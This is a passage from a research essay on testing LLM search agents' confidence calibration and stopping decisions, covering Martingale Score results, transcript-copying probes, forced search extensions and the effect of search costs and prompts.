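Abstaining in the second phase is only loosely similar to stopping a search, because an agent that stops searching usually gives an answer. The fourth phase is closer to a search, because the instructions described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for help. Low confidence therefore led the model to seek more information, as it should in a search.

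But the models never received that help and weren't penalized for requesting it, so they didn't have to weigh what another search might find against a penalty for searching.

### Predictable changes of mind

If researchers record a model's confidence throughout its work, they can also test whether it changes its mind like a Bayesian. A Bayesian's current belief gives no clue about which way the next piece of evidence will move it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this fact to test models as they reason. They fit the line

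Δb = β₀ + β₁b

where b is the model's belief before a step of reasoning and Δb is the change during that step. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, whatever the model is reasoning about.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts, debates about values and decisions to accept academic papers, with three kinds of prompt. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for debates about values. A score of 0.037 means that the gap between a belief of 80% and one of 20% grows in a single step from 60 points to about 62. Ten steps with the same effect would widen it to 86.

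Random error in measuring the first belief would push the slope down, so it can't explain the positive scores, but the way people and models write might. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed a claim; the models didn't state probabilities themselves. A model that introduces its view cautiously and ends with a firm conclusion could seem to grow more certain even if its probabilities stayed the same. GPT-4o's estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human readers, but the readers could have been responding to the same change in tone.

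In forecasts, the combinations of model and prompt with larger scores tended to be less accurate, but the researchers didn't find that link for decisions about papers. They tested only reasoning and left searches for new evidence to future work.

Applying this test to a search agent requires tracking its probability for a single claim throughout the search. Suppose a Bayesian agent thinks the Panama Canal and another canal are equally likely to be the longer, then receives a hint that is right two times in three. Whichever canal the hint names, the agent's confidence in its best answer rises from 50% to 67%. This rise is predictable even though the agent has updated correctly. Its probability that the Panama Canal is longer, however, is as likely to fall to 33% as to rise to 67%, so the test should use that probability.

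### Cutting searches short and extending them

The design that separated confidence errors from stopping errors in people can do the same for a search agent. *DualStake* (2026) measures agents' confidence at each step of a search, whereas most earlier work measured it only after the answer. The experiment would also randomize when the search ends.

After every search, the experimenter copies the agent's entire transcript. In the copy, she asks the agent for its best answer and the probability that it is right. She then deletes the copy so that her question can't affect the rest of the run. As in the human version, she ends some runs at random points, and randomly selects some agents that are ready to answer to make three more searches first.

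She again scores calibration separately for each number of searches. With 400 different questions that each took the same number of searches, she could measure a hit rate near 60% to within about 5 points.

Suppose two agents each stop after two searches, and both are right 60% of the time. One states 60% confidence and the other states 95%. The first is calibrated and the second is overconfident by 35 percentage points, even though they searched the same number of times and were equally accurate.

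We still don't know whether either agent should have stopped. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and the forced extensions show that three more searches would raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, which makes those searches worth 15 cents together. Both agents stopped too soon if each search costs 2 cents, but they were right to stop if each costs 10 cents.

At 2 cents a search, both agents stopped too early, but for different reasons. The agent that reported 95% confidence had at most 5 cents to gain by its own estimate, less than the 6 cents that three searches would cost. If it acted on that estimate, better calibration should make it search for longer. The agent that reported 60% confidence stopped despite estimating a 40% chance of being wrong. It might have underestimated what another search would find, or it might not have considered the value of searching at all.

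### Replaying the same evidence

An experimenter can restart an agent repeatedly from the same transcript, whereas she can't make a person forget a search and repeat it. If she restarts the agent 20 times and it answers instead of searching further in 14 of them, its chance of stopping at that point is about 70%. She can also ask for its confidence each time to measure how much its stated confidence varies on the same evidence. If the agent stops mainly when its stated confidence is high by chance, fresh copies should be less confident on average than the one that stopped.

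Restarting also lets researchers compare stopping with continuing on the same question. In a human experiment, people who stop early may be more able or have easier questions than those who continue. With an agent, one copy can answer while another makes three more searches, so any consistent difference between them is due to the extra searches.

The experimenter can also change one thing at a time. She can remove a document to see whether confidence falls as much as accuracy, or reorder the documents, which shouldn't matter if their order carries no information. She can also give the same documents to a copy of the model that didn't choose the queries. If the original is more confident than the copy but no more accurate, it may be giving too much weight to its own work, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected of models that rated their own answers.

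Shao and colleagues have already exchanged evidence between different agents. When Search-R1 wrote answers from the other agents' searches, the F1 score, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct one, rose by 1.27 points on average. Agents therefore differ in how well they use the same evidence, as well as in what they find. Li and colleagues controlled the evidence even more tightly, but their models didn't choose what to look for, so the results can show whether a model understands a set of documents, but not whether it searched in a one-sided way.

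As with repeated runs of a benchmark, restarting one search many times doesn't replace testing more questions.

### Costs, prompts and habits

It is harder to judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, because it is unclear what the agent loses by searching. A person gives up time or money. The experimenter can tell an agent that each search costs 2 cents, but the agent won't lose any money and may ignore the instruction. Kale's models could make only two searches, and Xuan and colleagues compare their method with another that penalises unnecessary searches during training. Agents from such different settings could reasonably stop at different points. An experimenter can still calculate whether an agent stopped at the best point for its user, given the user's costs, but this measures how useful the system is rather than whether the agent was rational.

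Questions about confidence can also change an agent's behaviour. In the second phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, adding the option to abstain changed which of the four answers GPT-4o gave the highest probability in 18% of cases. Gemma rarely abstained under the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers had to try 20 other wordings. Asking a copy of the agent prevents the question from affecting the search, but the confidence the copy states may not be the confidence that determines when the agent stops. In the same experiment, confidence in words and confidence from token probabilities were only weakly related, and each independently helped predict abstention.

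An experimenter who forces an agent to keep searching may underestimate what a more persistent agent could have learned, because an agent that usually stops after two searches may write poor queries for the third and fourth. She also needs to use a saved collection of documents, because live search results change, and to make sure that the first document doesn't state the answer.

Finally, an agent may stop searching out of habit. The four trained agents that Shao and colleagues tested came from the same original model, but the share of searches in which they answered without good evidence ranged from 23% to 46%. Their training must account for much of that difference. To detect a habit, the experimenter can vary the price of a search and the quality of the first results. An agent that weighs the price of a search against its benefit should search less when the price rises and more when the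 first results are poor, so an agent that makes two searches every time isn't weighing them.
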